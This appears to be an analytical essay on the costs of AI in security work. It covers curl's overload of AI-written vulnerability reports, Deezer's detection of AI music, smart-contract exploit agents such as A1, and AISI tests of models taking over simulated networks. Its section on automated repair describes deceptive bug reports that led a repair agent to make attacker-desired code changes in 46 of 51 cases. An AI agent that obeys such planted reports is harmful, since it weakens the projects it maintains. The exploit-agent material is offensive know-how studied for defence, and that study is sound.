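The rate of wrong declines is hard to measure. When a bank approves a fraudulent payment, the cardholder usually disputes it, but a declined payment leaves nothing to dispute. The bank could let a random sample of flagged payments through to see how many turn out to be fraud. In this example, letting through one in 20 would mean accepting about 50 fraudulent payments, worth nearly $5,000 in total. Estimates from complaints are cheaper, but they miss customers who switch to a different card without saying anything.

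A refusal by an AI service usually does less harm, because the user can often rephrase the question. Anthropic's cheapest system refused 500 real queries per million, and the cascade of two classifiers refused 360. Some of the extra 140 may have been attacks. If running the model costs 1 cent a query, and the earlier system again added 23 percent, switching from the cascade to the cheapest system saves about $560 per million queries, or $4 for each extra refusal. That is probably more than the harm to a user with a casual question, but far less than the value of an afternoon's work lost by a biologist.

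## Cheap submissions and overloaded reviewers

So far, every item that needed review got it, at a price of $5 or 10 cents. But some channels depend on a few reviewers with fixed hours, and their owners can't quickly hire more. Such a channel is overloaded when submissions arrive faster than the reviewers can resolve them. AI makes this more likely because it cuts the sender's cost to almost nothing, while each submission still takes a reviewer's time. These submissions are all sent for review, unlike the ordinary traffic that triggers false alarms. Some senders may be attackers, but many want a reward or think they are helping.

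### How a backlog grows

When arrivals exceed what the reviewers can handle:

backlog = (arrivals per week − reviews per week) × number of weeks

Suppose a volunteer team has 14 hours a week for reports of security flaws, and each report takes 3.5 hours of its members' time. The team can resolve four reports a week. It keeps up if two arrive each week, but if eight arrive, the backlog grows by four a week. After ten weeks, 40 reports are waiting and a new one will wait ten weeks. After a year, the backlog is 208 and the wait is a year. If 5 percent of the reports are genuine, about ten of those unread reports describe real flaws.

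Doubling the team's hours would match the eight arrivals exactly, but this wouldn't be enough because reports arrive unevenly. In the simplest standard model of a queue, with random arrivals and review times, the average number of reports waiting or under review is u ÷ (1 − u), where u is arrivals divided by capacity. That average is 1 report at half capacity, 9 at 90 percent and 99 at 99 percent. At full capacity, the queue has no stable average and keeps growing. Bursts also take a long time to clear. A team that can resolve four reports a week and normally gets two would need nine weeks to clear an extra 18.

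### False reports at curl

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet and has an estimated 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about the problem as it developed. In 2019, the project began paying bounties for genuine reports of security flaws. By July 2025 it had paid just over $90,000 for 81 reports, or about $1,100 each, according to Stenberg's *Death by a thousand slops* (2025).

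A sender can make money even if almost all of their reports are wrong. Having GPT-6 Luna read 50,000 tokens of code and write a 2,000-token report would cost 0.6 cents, so the sender would break even if about one report in 185,000 earned the average bounty. Models cost more in 2025, but not enough to change this.

By mid-2025, curl was getting about two reports a week. Stenberg classed a fifth of them as "AI slop", meaning AI-written junk, and only about 5 percent of all reports described real vulnerabilities. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) puts the long-term share of reports describing real vulnerabilities at 15 percent. Three or four of the seven people on the security team worked on each report, for between half an hour and three hours each. Some of them had perhaps three hours a week for curl, so one bad report could take up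 all of that time.

LWN describes several ways Stenberg tried to discourage such reports. He required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little. He also considered a refundable fee but thought it hostile for an open project. ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project* recounts that seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and Stenberg decided to end the bounty. Without it, anyone who only wanted the money had nothing to gain from a lucky guess.

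### Better reports and more work

In April, Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop was no longer a problem for curl and that the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities was back to 15 or 16 percent. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and nearly all of them involved AI. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend, so the end of curl's bounty is unlikely to explain it. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, according to etn.se's *New problem*.

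By late May, curl was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate (Stenberg 2026, *The pressure*). One Thursday, it received 18 in 24 hours, which Stenberg equated to two months' worth of reports two years earlier (*Daniel's week* email, 18 May 2026). The table uses these figures and assumes 3.5 hours of review for every report.

| | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
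| Reports per week | 2 | 7 |
| Share confirmed as vulnerabilities | 5% | 15% |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities per week | 0.1 | about 1 |
| Reports reviewed per confirmed vulnerability | 20 | about 7 |
| Review hours per week | 7 | 24.5 |

Review became three times as productive, but the team had over three times as much of it to do. The table understates the increase in work because a genuine report takes longer to handle than a false one, so better reports can make overload worse. The team can close a false report once it has shown that the claim is wrong. For a real vulnerability, somebody has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an explanation for users.

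The security reports delayed other work, and in June Stenberg apologised for leaving contributors' changes waiting (he repeats the apology in his *Daniel's week* email of 5 June 2026). Curl then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. The maintainers caught up on other work and took holidays, and Stenberg called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026, and accompanying posts).

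But a pause mostly delays reports, and some of those can be important. On 15 September, an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a curl user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the same report had arrived in early July, it would have waited about a month.

Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* and neighbouring posts explain that curl has handled all but the most serious vulnerabilities in public since 26 October. Each report takes as much work as before. Outsiders can now do some of it, but attackers can see a weakness before users have the fix. The project has also become stricter about what counts as a vulnerability, to spend less time on flaws that would almost never affect anyone. By November it had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, as many as the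 bounty had produced in about six years.

### Why Deezer can keep up

Deezer, a music streaming service in Paris, gets far more AI-made submissions than curl. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of streams. Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) reports that by October the company had detected more than 42 million such tracks and kept them out of its recommendations. It also announces a setting that lets users exclude AI music when they search.

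If the tracks averaged three minutes, listening to 90,000 of them would take 4,500 hours a day, or the full working day of about 560 people. The listeners would also be bad at identifying AI music, since 97 percent of respondents in a survey that Deezer commissioned couldn't tell it from human music in a blind test. The company's software checks instead for traces that music generators leave in the audio, which are usually inaudible and rarely occur in real recordings.

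Deezer says the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. On a day with 90,000 of each, it would miss about 180 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than nine human tracks. Nearly every flag would be right, partly because half of the uploads are AI-made, whereas attacks on most channels are rare. The figures come from Deezer, which also sells the software, and a new generator might leave traces the software doesn't recognise.

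Deezer never recommends AI music, so the small share of streams doesn't show that listeners dislike it. Up to 85 percent of the streams these tracks got in 2025 were fake plays meant to collect royalties. Deezer doesn't pay for plays it identifies as fake.

Deezer's software only has to determine whether AI generated a track, and listeners can judge the song's quality for themselves. An AI label would be useless to curl's reviewers, because AI now helps to write good reports as well as bad ones. The reviewers have to establish whether a claim about a large and complicated program is true, and a false report can be as detailed as a true one.

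Mistakes also do more harm at curl. An AI track that Deezer misses might get some recommendations it shouldn't have, but a real flaw that curl dismisses stays in billions of installations. Deezer can also leave a track unheard indefinitely, or delete it after six months without a play, as it now plans to do, while curl can't safely ignore or delete a report it hasn't read.

### The cost of attacking automated repair

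An AI agent could save reviewers' time by reading each bug report and writing the fix. Happe and colleagues warn that this too favours attackers, because attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending. They take the figure from *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk* (Przymus, Happe and Cito, 2025), where it has a narrower meaning.

Przymus and colleagues had a small AI model write 51 deceptive bug reports for copies of five well-known Python projects. Some complained that an earlier security fix had broken something and asked for the fix to be removed, while others only tried to waste effort. A repair agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a code change in response to every report, and 46 of the changes did what the attacker wanted.

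| Step | Average cost per report | Relative to writing the report |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the deceptive report | $0.0003 | 1 |
| Checking it with the best single filter | $0.0027 | about 9 |
| Running the repair agent on it | $0.87 | about 3,000 |

The "thousandth" is closer to a three-thousandth, and it compares the cost of writing a report with the cost of running the repair agent. The agent is the service under attack, and the project would pay to run it on honest reports too. Inspection costs only about nine times as much as the attempt. Much of the larger gap exists because the attacker used a small, cheap model and the repair agent used a much more expensive one. If a model as cheap as Luna can now do the repairs, the gap is much smaller.

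The figures leave out the time people spend reviewing the agent's changes, which could easily cost more than 87 cents. They also leave out the attacker's labour and accounts.

The filter caught 24 of the 51 reports, or 47 percent. If the project discards every report the filter flags, it saves an average of about 41 cents of repair work for each malicious report that arrives. The filter pays for itself once about one report in 150 is malicious, even before counting the harm from bad changes to the code. But it also flagged 3 of 100 real reports from one of the projects, and discarding those would lose honest bug reports.

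### Can AI reviewers clear the queue?

If an AI reviewer cost as much per report as the repair agent, checking eight reports would cost about $7. People would need 28 hours, which would cost $2,800 at $100 an hour. The AI reviewer would therefore be far cheaper if it could do the whole job.

The example team receives eight reports a week and can resolve four, so it needs a model to settle more than half of them. In 2026, about 15 percent of curl's reports described vulnerabilities and about 43 percent described ordinary bugs, so even a perfect AI reviewer could dismiss only the remaining 42 percent. At those rates, nearly five reports a week would still reach the team, and the backlog would grow more slowly but not stop growing. The model would also have to shorten the work on genuine reports, for instance by reproducing the flaw and drafting a fix. If that cut the team's time per report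 from 3.5 hours to two, the team could handle seven a week and would keep up.

Curl's experience suggests that models can do part of this. On 5 November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs at all, and in the last case the suggested fix would have created the flaw that the report warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports identified real problems, but far fewer were vulnerabilities than the service claimed. Some of its proposed fixes were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work out the fix. When Stenberg wrote, 11 of the bugs were still unresolved.

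An organisation with more staff can handle far more reports. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. According to Pesoli and colleagues, Mozilla's system runs AI agents on top of existing testing tools, removes duplicate findings and follows each bug through to a released fix. They expect maintainers' time for reviewing and releasing fixes to be the scarce resource, especially in open-source projects, where that time doesn't grow with the number of reports.

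When a project uses a model to review reports, attackers can also make it spend money. At Przymus and colleagues' prices, 100,000 reports designed only to waste effort would cost about $30 to write and $268 to filter. The best filter caught only two of the eight such reports in their test. If three quarters got through, running the repair agent on them would cost about $65,000. The project could cap its spending, but genuine reports would then have to wait behind false ones for part of the budget.

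## Equal tools with unequal payoffs: scanning smart contracts

Writing a deceptive bug report and repairing software are different jobs, so their costs can be expected to differ. Smart contracts allow a fairer comparison because a thief and a defender can run the same AI agent on the same code. A smart contract is a program that holds cryptocurrency and pays it out by fixed rules, and often nobody can change the program or reverse its payments. A simulated theft puts a dollar figure on both the attack and its prevention.

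Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, calculate that a thief breaks even on flaws worth $6,000, while a defender with the same agent needs flaws worth $60,000. They warn that this gap could make defensive scanning "economically unsustainable". The arithmetic is correct, but their defender is an outsider working for a reward. The calculation is very different for a contract's owner.

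### How A1 robs a contract

Gervais and Zhou's system, A1, gives a language model six tools for reading a contract and testing attacks on it. The model writes a program meant to steal from the contract and runs it on a copy of the blockchain as it stood on a chosen date. If the attempt fails, the model sees what went wrong and tries again, up to five attempts in total. A1 reports a flaw only if the program ends with more money than it started with, so it raises few false alarms.

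One of the contracts let any user take ownership of it. A1's first attempt failed because it lacked permission to create new tokens. On the second attempt, it took ownership and created the tokens but had no market where it could sell them. On the third, it redeemed them through the project's withdrawal function and made about $3,900.

The researchers tested A1 in mid-2025 on 36 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2021 and 2025. They ran six models twice on each contract, and the 432 runs cost $335 in total. A1 succeeded in 124 of the runs and at least once on 26 of the 36 contracts. On VERITE, a standard set of past thefts, A1 solved 17 of 27 cases, or 63 percent, while an older automated tool called ItyFuzz solved 10.

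That 63 percent pools 12 runs per contract, which together cost about $9. The best single model, OpenAI's o3-pro, succeeded in 54 percent of its runs at an average of $3.59 each. The two cheapest models succeeded in 15 and 18 percent of their runs, at about 3 cents each. One contract accounted for $8.59 million of the $9.33 million in simulated takings, and five of the 26 successes yielded almost nothing.

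All 36 contracts had a known flaw, and the models' training data may have included accounts of some of the thefts. But A1 solved five cases that happened after its best model's training cutoff, so it wasn't only repeating published accounts.

### Where $6,000 and $60,000 come from

The model has two players, a thief and a bounty hunter who reports flaws to owners for a reward. Both scan every new contract, at a cost c of $3 per contract. A share ρ of contracts, one in 1,000, has an exploitable flaw, and each player finds it first half the time. The thief takes the full value V of any flaw it finds first, while the hunter receives a share b of that value, set at 10 percent.

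thief's expected profit per scan = ρV ÷ 2 − c

hunter's expected profit per scan = ρbV ÷ 2 − c

Setting each profit to zero gives the break-even values:

thief: V = 2c ÷ ρ = $6,000

hunter: V = 2c ÷ (bρ) = $60,000

A player needs an average of 1,000 scans to find a flaw and 2,000 to win one. Those 2,000 scans cost $6,000. A thief breaks even on a flaw worth $6,000, but a hunter needs one worth $60,000 to earn a $6,000 bounty.

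Between the two values, only the thief has reason to scan. Above $60,000 both do, though the thief earns far more. If every flaw were worth $100,000, the thief would make $47 per scan and the hunter $2. Gervais and Zhou point out that either side can also spend its winnings on more scans. A $100,000 theft would fund about 33,000 further scans, and the matching $10,000 bounty about 3,300.

### Changing the assumptions

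| Change to the model | Thief breaks even at | Hunter breaks even at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $6,000 | $60,000 | 10 times |
| A scan costs $3.59 | $7,180 | $71,800 | 10 times |
| A scan finds 54% of flaws | $7,600 | $76,000 | 10 times |
| One contract in 1,425 has a flaw | $8,550 | $85,500 | 10 times |
| Ten equal players race for each flaw | $30,000 | $300,000 | 10 times |
| The bounty is 50% | $6,000 | $12,000 | 2 times |

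Gervais and Zhou describe $3 as the 95th percentile of o3-pro's costs, meaning that 95 percent of runs should cost less. But o3-pro's runs averaged $3.59, so $3 is almost certainly too low for that model. It isn't too low for every model, since the scans Anthropic backed later in 2025 cost $1.22 each.

The model also assumes that a scan never misses a flaw. The 54 percent row instead uses o3-pro's success rate and assumes that the two players miss flaws independently, so each sometimes wins because the other missed the flaw. If they always miss the same flaws, as two users of one AI model might, the thief's break-even value rises to about $11,000.

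The rate of one flaw in 1,000 contracts is also an assumption, though the October scan described earlier found a similar rate, with two flaws in 2,849 contracts. Large projects appear to have far more. Immunefi, a company that hosts bounty programmes for cryptocurrency projects, found that 93.9 percent of programmes at least five years old had paid for a critical flaw. One programme can cover many contracts and many versions of each, so this figure can't be converted into a rate per scan.

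The assumption of an even race is harder to defend. If hunters stay away from flaws worth less than $60,000, as the model predicts, a lone thief has no rival there and breaks even at $3,000. A head start also matters. Gervais and Zhou looked at 19 of the old flaws and found that about half had been open for more than 24 days before a thief used them. They estimate that o3-pro would have found a flaw in time in 46.5 percent of cases if it had started immediately, and in 21 percent if a week late. Those thieves probably had no comparable agent, so defenders may now have less time.

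A higher bounty also makes honest researchers more likely to reach a severe flaw before criminals do, in a model by Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang that *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) builds on. Suppose that doubling the bounty to 20 percent raised the hunter's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. The hunter would break even at $25,000 and the thief at $7,500, a ratio of about 3.3. With the larger payment alone, the ratio would be 5.

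In the original model, however, the gap between the two break-even values comes entirely from the bounty. Both players have the same c, ρ and chance of winning, so these cancel when one break-even value is divided by the other, leaving only 1 ÷ b.

Ten percent is a realistic figure, since Immunefi recommends it as the minimum for critical flaws when a project's reward depends on the funds at risk. But minimum and maximum payments can change the share greatly. One programme on Immunefi pays 10 percent, with a minimum of $50,000 and a maximum of $1 million. A critical flaw that exposed $20,000 would earn its finder $50,000, more than a thief could steal, while one that exposed $100 million would earn $1 million, or 1 percent. Both bounties are far above the $6,000 the hunter needs, so the hunter has reason to scan this programme's contracts for critical flaws of any size.

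### What the owner gains

An outsider who finds a flaw earns a bounty, while the people whose money is in the contract avoid losing the whole value V. In The Register's *At last, a use case for AI agents with sky-high ROI* (2025), Zhou advised project teams to run tools like A1 on their own contracts because they have as much at stake as the attacker.

Suppose an owner scans one contract before releasing it. Nobody else can reach the code yet, so there is no race, and finding the flaw saves the full loss L. The scan pays when

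ρL > c, or L > $3 ÷ 0.001 = $3,000

The owner therefore breaks even at half the thief's $6,000 and a twentieth of the hunter's $60,000.

This assumes that the scan finds every flaw, that a thief would have found any flaw left in the contract, and that the repair is free. If the scan finds only 54 percent of flaws, the owner's break-even loss rises to about $5,500. The break-even loss also rises by the full cost of a repair, because the owner pays for one only when there is a flaw to fix. With a scan that finds every flaw, a $5,000 repair raises the break-even loss to $8,000.

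Who bears the loss matters more. If depositors would lose the money and the owner would bear only a tenth of the damage, through compensation or lost business, the owner breaks even when the total potential loss is $30,000. An owner who rescans every month for three years pays $108. If the chance of a flaw is still one in 1,000 over the whole period, the owner's potential loss has to exceed $108,000 to justify the scans. Rescanning makes more sense when the contract changes or a clearly better model appears.

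Owners can also write safety rules into the contract before release. *Smart Contract Invariants Protect Against Cybercriminals* (2026) describes rules that the contract checks during every transaction, blocking any transaction that would break one. The researchers added these rules to contracts that thieves had robbed and replayed 28 attacks, all of which failed. They already knew what each attack looked like, so the result is weak evidence of how often a developer would think of the right rule in advance.

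### Contracts that nobody looks after

An owner who has retired a contract won't scan it and may be unable to act on a warning. In June 2026 a thief took about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a service that Aztec Labs had retired three years earlier. The Defiant reports that the company had no administrator keys and couldn't pause or change the contracts. Within days, another retired Aztec product that the company couldn't control lost about $2.2 million, according to The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026).

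Smaller thefts of this kind have become common. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counts 33 attacks on outdated tokens and old contracts on one blockchain, BNB Chain, in the first half of the year. Each caused losses of $10,000 to a few hundred thousand dollars, so some would fall in the range where Gervais and Zhou's thief makes money and their hunter doesn't. Beosin says that attackers use AI to scan old contracts in bulk. CertiK, another security company, counted 73 attacks on code at least a year old in the same six months, compared with 45 in all of 2025. Its investigator Natalie Newson said in an article republished by LCX that AI use in a particular theft is hard to prove, so the rise is only circumstantial evidence that attackers are using it.

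If nobody is left to pay a bounty, b is zero and the hunter can't break even at any value. Volunteers sometimes rescue the money by exploiting the flaw before a thief does. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* describes a rescue of about $1.5 million. But rescuers run a serious legal risk because they take other people's money without permission, at least temporarily.

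Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor* agreement reduces this risk. It lets rescuers act during an attack if they return the money within 72 hours, and it sets their reward at 10 percent of what they recover, up to $1 million. Thirty-three projects have adopted it. According to Security Alliance's *Safe Harbor for Whitehats*, the agreement does not cover rescuers who act before an attack has begun. An abandoned project may also have nobody left to sign it. Users who can still withdraw their money from an abandoned project's contract would be wise to do so.

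### Finding, exploiting and fixing a flaw

A thief and a bounty hunter do the same work until one steals the money and the other reports the flaw, so we can reasonably assume they are equally capable. An owner also has to fix the flaw. CyberChainBench, the set of past thefts that Huang and colleagues used to price exploits, also tests AI agents on detecting and patching flaws.

In the detection task, an agent receives a contract's address and must name the flawed function and the type of flaw. In the exploitation task, it receives both answers and must carry out the theft. Its score is the average share of the original thief's profit that it takes. In the patching task, it also receives the record of the attack and must write a version of the contract that blocks the attack without breaking past legitimate transactions.

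| Model | Detection: score, cost per case | Exploitation: score, cost per case | Patching: score, cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 37.5%, $1.30 | 43.7%, $2.39 | 23.4%, $2.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.8%, $0.59 | 42.3%, $4.45 | 21.3%, $4.92 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 22.6%, $0.05 | 36.6%, $0.37 | 7.4%, $0.59 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.2%, $1.77 | 20.2%, $14.92 | 1.1%, $21.86 |

For GPT-5.5, cost divided by score comes to $3.47 per correct detection, $5.47 for the equivalent of one complete theft and $9.87 per working patch. A patch costs about twice as much as a theft with GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, and eight times as much with DeepSeek. The comparison is rough because the agents attempted 200 thefts but only 94 patches, and they earned credit for partial thefts but not for partial patches. However, they had more help with patching. Newer models would probably do better at all three tasks.

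Even so, $9.87 is trivial beside the benchmark's median theft of $49,000. The failure rate is a bigger problem for the owner. GPT-5.5's patches stopped the attack in 47.9 percent of cases, but about half of those patches also broke legitimate transactions. Gemini stopped 98.9 percent of attacks, nearly always with a crude patch that also locked out ordinary users. Such a patch is useless as a permanent repair, but it might protect the money in an emergency while a person writes a better one.

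Patching may be much easier before a contract is released. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* cites an earlier test in which GPT-5.2 fixed 90.2 percent of flaws when told which mechanism was broken. The agents in that test worked on a project's source files with the project's own tests, much as a developer would, though the models may have seen some of the flaws in training. After release, a patch may be impossible to install. Only 153 of the 541 contracts in CyberChainBench had a design that lets the owner replace the code.

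Owners should also expect agents to find fewer flaws in new code. Opus 4.7 detected 36.3 percent of the flaws behind thefts from before 2025, but 20.9 percent of those behind later thefts, which its training data did not cover. At that lower rate and 59 cents a scan, scanning would still break even for an owner who stood to lose about $2,800, provided that false alarms cost nothing.

CyberChainBench can't show what false alarms would cost, because its agents are told that every contract has a flaw. If one contract in 1,000 were flawed, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent would mean about ten false alarms for every real flaw. An owner could avoid most of these by accepting only reports that come with a working exploit, as A1 does, but would then miss flaws that agents can detect and can't exploit. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, the best agent detected 65 percent of the flaws behind recent thefts,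 but when five agents were each given 22 such cases to exploit, none completed a profitable theft.

### How far this applies to other software

The owner's main advantages apply to other software too. Any developer can scan a program before attackers see it, and preventing a loss is usually worth far more than the bounty for reporting the flaw. Ordinary software is also easier to repair after release than a smart contract, although users have to install the update.

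The $3 price doesn't apply to most other programs, because people have to confirm each flaw in them. Pesoli and colleagues add the costs of establishing the flaw's impact and delivering a fix. People have to do this work even for the software that runs Ethereum, the blockchain that hosts many of these contracts. *The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes the Ethereum Foundation's use of AI agents on that code and, as its title suggests, treats sorting their findings as the main job.

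The tenfold gap doesn't carry over either, because most bounties aren't a share of the money at risk. Curl no longer pays for reports. Its volunteers would bear almost none of the losses from a flaw, so they have little financial reason to scan. Companies that rely on curl have much more to lose, so it would make sense for them to pay for the scans and for the hours maintainers spend on the results.

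## Whether defenders must spend more on AI than attackers

A company that relies on curl could pay for one scan of its code or for a thousand, and it isn't obvious when to stop. Drew Breunig proposed a rule on his blog in April 2026. According to Breunig's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, defenders have to spend more tokens on finding a system's flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them. His argument has three steps:

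- A model that has more tokens to spend finds more ways into a system.
- The returns do not diminish, at least at the budgets tested so far.
- If a defender stops searching early, an attacker can keep going and find what the defender missed.

Breunig compares this to proof of work, in which computers compete to add the next entries to some cryptocurrencies' records. The computers guess the answer to a puzzle, and those with more computing power win more often.

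Breunig doesn't expect cheaper tokens to help defenders. Attackers will spend up to what a working attack is worth, so when prices fall they can buy more tokens. But defenders can split the cost of scanning shared code. If 1,000 companies that use the same open-source library each put $200 into scanning it, the library gets $200,000 of scanning, which is more than most of them could afford for their own code. Breunig adds that attackers also spend more on a popular library, because one flaw gives them access to many targets.

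### The simulated network attack

Breunig's evidence came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploration to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview had ten attempts, with 100 million tokens for each. It finished the attack in three attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Both models were still making progress as they approached the token limit.

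Breunig puts the cost at $12,500 per attempt, a figure that does not appear in AISI's report. That is $125 per million tokens, which is probably far too high, because an agent spends most of its tokens rereading earlier text, and input is cheaper than output. In earlier tests of other models with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Mythos Preview was an expensive model, so its runs may have cost much more.

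At $12,500 per attempt and three successes in ten, each takeover would cost about $41,700. An expert paid $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the same job, so an attacker would spend less by hiring one.

The test now looks easy for newer models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview also solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the April version could not finish. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted way in.

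| Simulated network | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The original 32-step attack | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The original 32-step attack | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The original 32-step attack | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | every completed run |
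| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Antipov (2026) reports in *Двенадцать попыток — двенадцать успехов. GPT-6.2 прошла сложнейший киберполигон AISI* that the fastest GPT-6.2 run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results.

### Whether returns diminish

Breunig is right that models kept improving with more tokens, but returns can still diminish while models improve. Across a set of separate hacking tasks, AISI found that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Doubling the tokens added about the same number of percentage points each time, so each equal gain took twice as many extra tokens as the one before.

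Suppose that a model needs more than 5 million tokens to have any chance at a task, and that each doubling beyond that adds 10 percentage points. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the costs are:

| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Tokens spent on the last 10 points | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10% | 5 million | 100 million |
| 20 million | 20% | 10 million | 100 million |
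| 40 million | 30% | 20 million | 133 million |
| 80 million | 40% | 40 million | 200 million |

On this curve, an attacker uses the fewest tokens per success when each attempt has a budget of about 14 million tokens, or 2.7 times the minimum. An attacker who can start afresh would therefore do better with many short attempts than with a few long ones. In AISI's measurements, too, the number of tokens per success falls at first as the budget grows, then rises as extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

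Long attacks, though, require many tokens even at minimum. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished the 32-step attack on fewer than 30 million tokens. It also reports that newer models gain more from a bigger token budget than older models do. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the tasks they could do reliably from about 2 hours of expert work to 14. Twenty times the tokens therefore made the tasks seven times as long, a diminishing but still large return.

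### More tokens or a better model

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, thinks proof of work is the wrong comparison. Enough guessing will always solve a cryptocurrency puzzle, but a program has only so many meaningful paths for a model to explore. Once repeated runs have covered them, he argues, further runs add nothing, and the limit is the model's intelligence.

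Sanfilippo's example is a flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The code didn't check where a certain range of data began. This was harmless by itself, but together with a number that could overflow, it let the program enter a branch that should have been unreachable. He tried a weaker open model, which sometimes flagged the missing check or the overflow without identifying how they combined. He expects it would miss the connection however many times it was run. He also notes that a somewhat better model may be less likely to report the flaw, because it makes fewer lucky guesses but still can't connect the two bugs.

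The two positions fit into one formula. If a single run finds a particular flaw with probability s, then:

chance of finding it in M runs = 1 − (1 − s)^M

If s, the chance that a single run succeeds, is zero, more runs are useless, as Sanfilippo says. If s is one in 1,000, 1,000 runs give a 63 percent chance of at least one success and 3,000 runs give 95 percent, so a bigger budget helps a great deal. A model with an s of one in 100 reaches 63 percent in 100 runs.

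The OpenBSD search needed both a capable model and many runs. Pesoli and colleagues write that Anthropic made about 1,000 runs for under $20,000 in total, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

AISI's results mostly support Sanfilippo's view that the model matters. GPT-6 Astra always solved Zero Energy, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, and spending more on the older model might never have closed that gap. The results give less support to his claim that more search eventually stops helping. Older models leveled off quickly, but recent ones were still improving at 100 million tokens. The tests also measured attacks on networks, while his claim is about finding flaws in code, so they don't settle whether he is right.

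If better models matter most, a defender who gets one early can be better off than an attacker who spends more. For this reason, Anthropic gave makers of critical software access to Mythos Preview before the public. The head start may be short. AISI found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

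### Finding a flaw and fixing it

Breunig's rule counts only the tokens each side spends searching for flaws. An attacker still has to turn a flaw into a working attack, and a defender is no safer until somebody fixes the flaw and users install the fix.

Pesoli and colleagues report that Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in Firefox. The attempts produced two crude exploits that worked only in a test version without some of the browser's security features.

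On the defenders' side, Claude Opus 4.6 scanned nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking 112 reports would cost between $5,600 and $56,000, depending on the specialist's speed and pay. That is $255 to $2,545 for each genuine vulnerability, excluding the cost of a fix. They assume the model cost $5,000 to $20,000, so checking could easily cost more than searching.

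A good repair lasts and protects everyone who installs it. Suppose a defender spends $3,000 to find, check and fix a flaw, and ten attackers later spend $1,000 each to find the same one. Together the attackers have spent more than three times as much as the defender, but they can't use the flaw against anyone who installed the repair.

Many users don't update in time. VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks on known flaws, found 884 flaws that were first known to be exploited in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. Attackers had used 29 percent of them by the day they were officially published. Most of the others probably had a fix before the first known attack, since software makers usually publish a flaw and its fix together. VulnCheck also confirmed attacks on only about 1 percent of the flaws catalogued that year, so defenders can save a lot of work by fixing the likely targets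 first.

AI could lengthen the delay. The Record reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned of a "patch wave", in which new flaws appear faster than most organisations can fix them.

### Why defenders can't automate as freely

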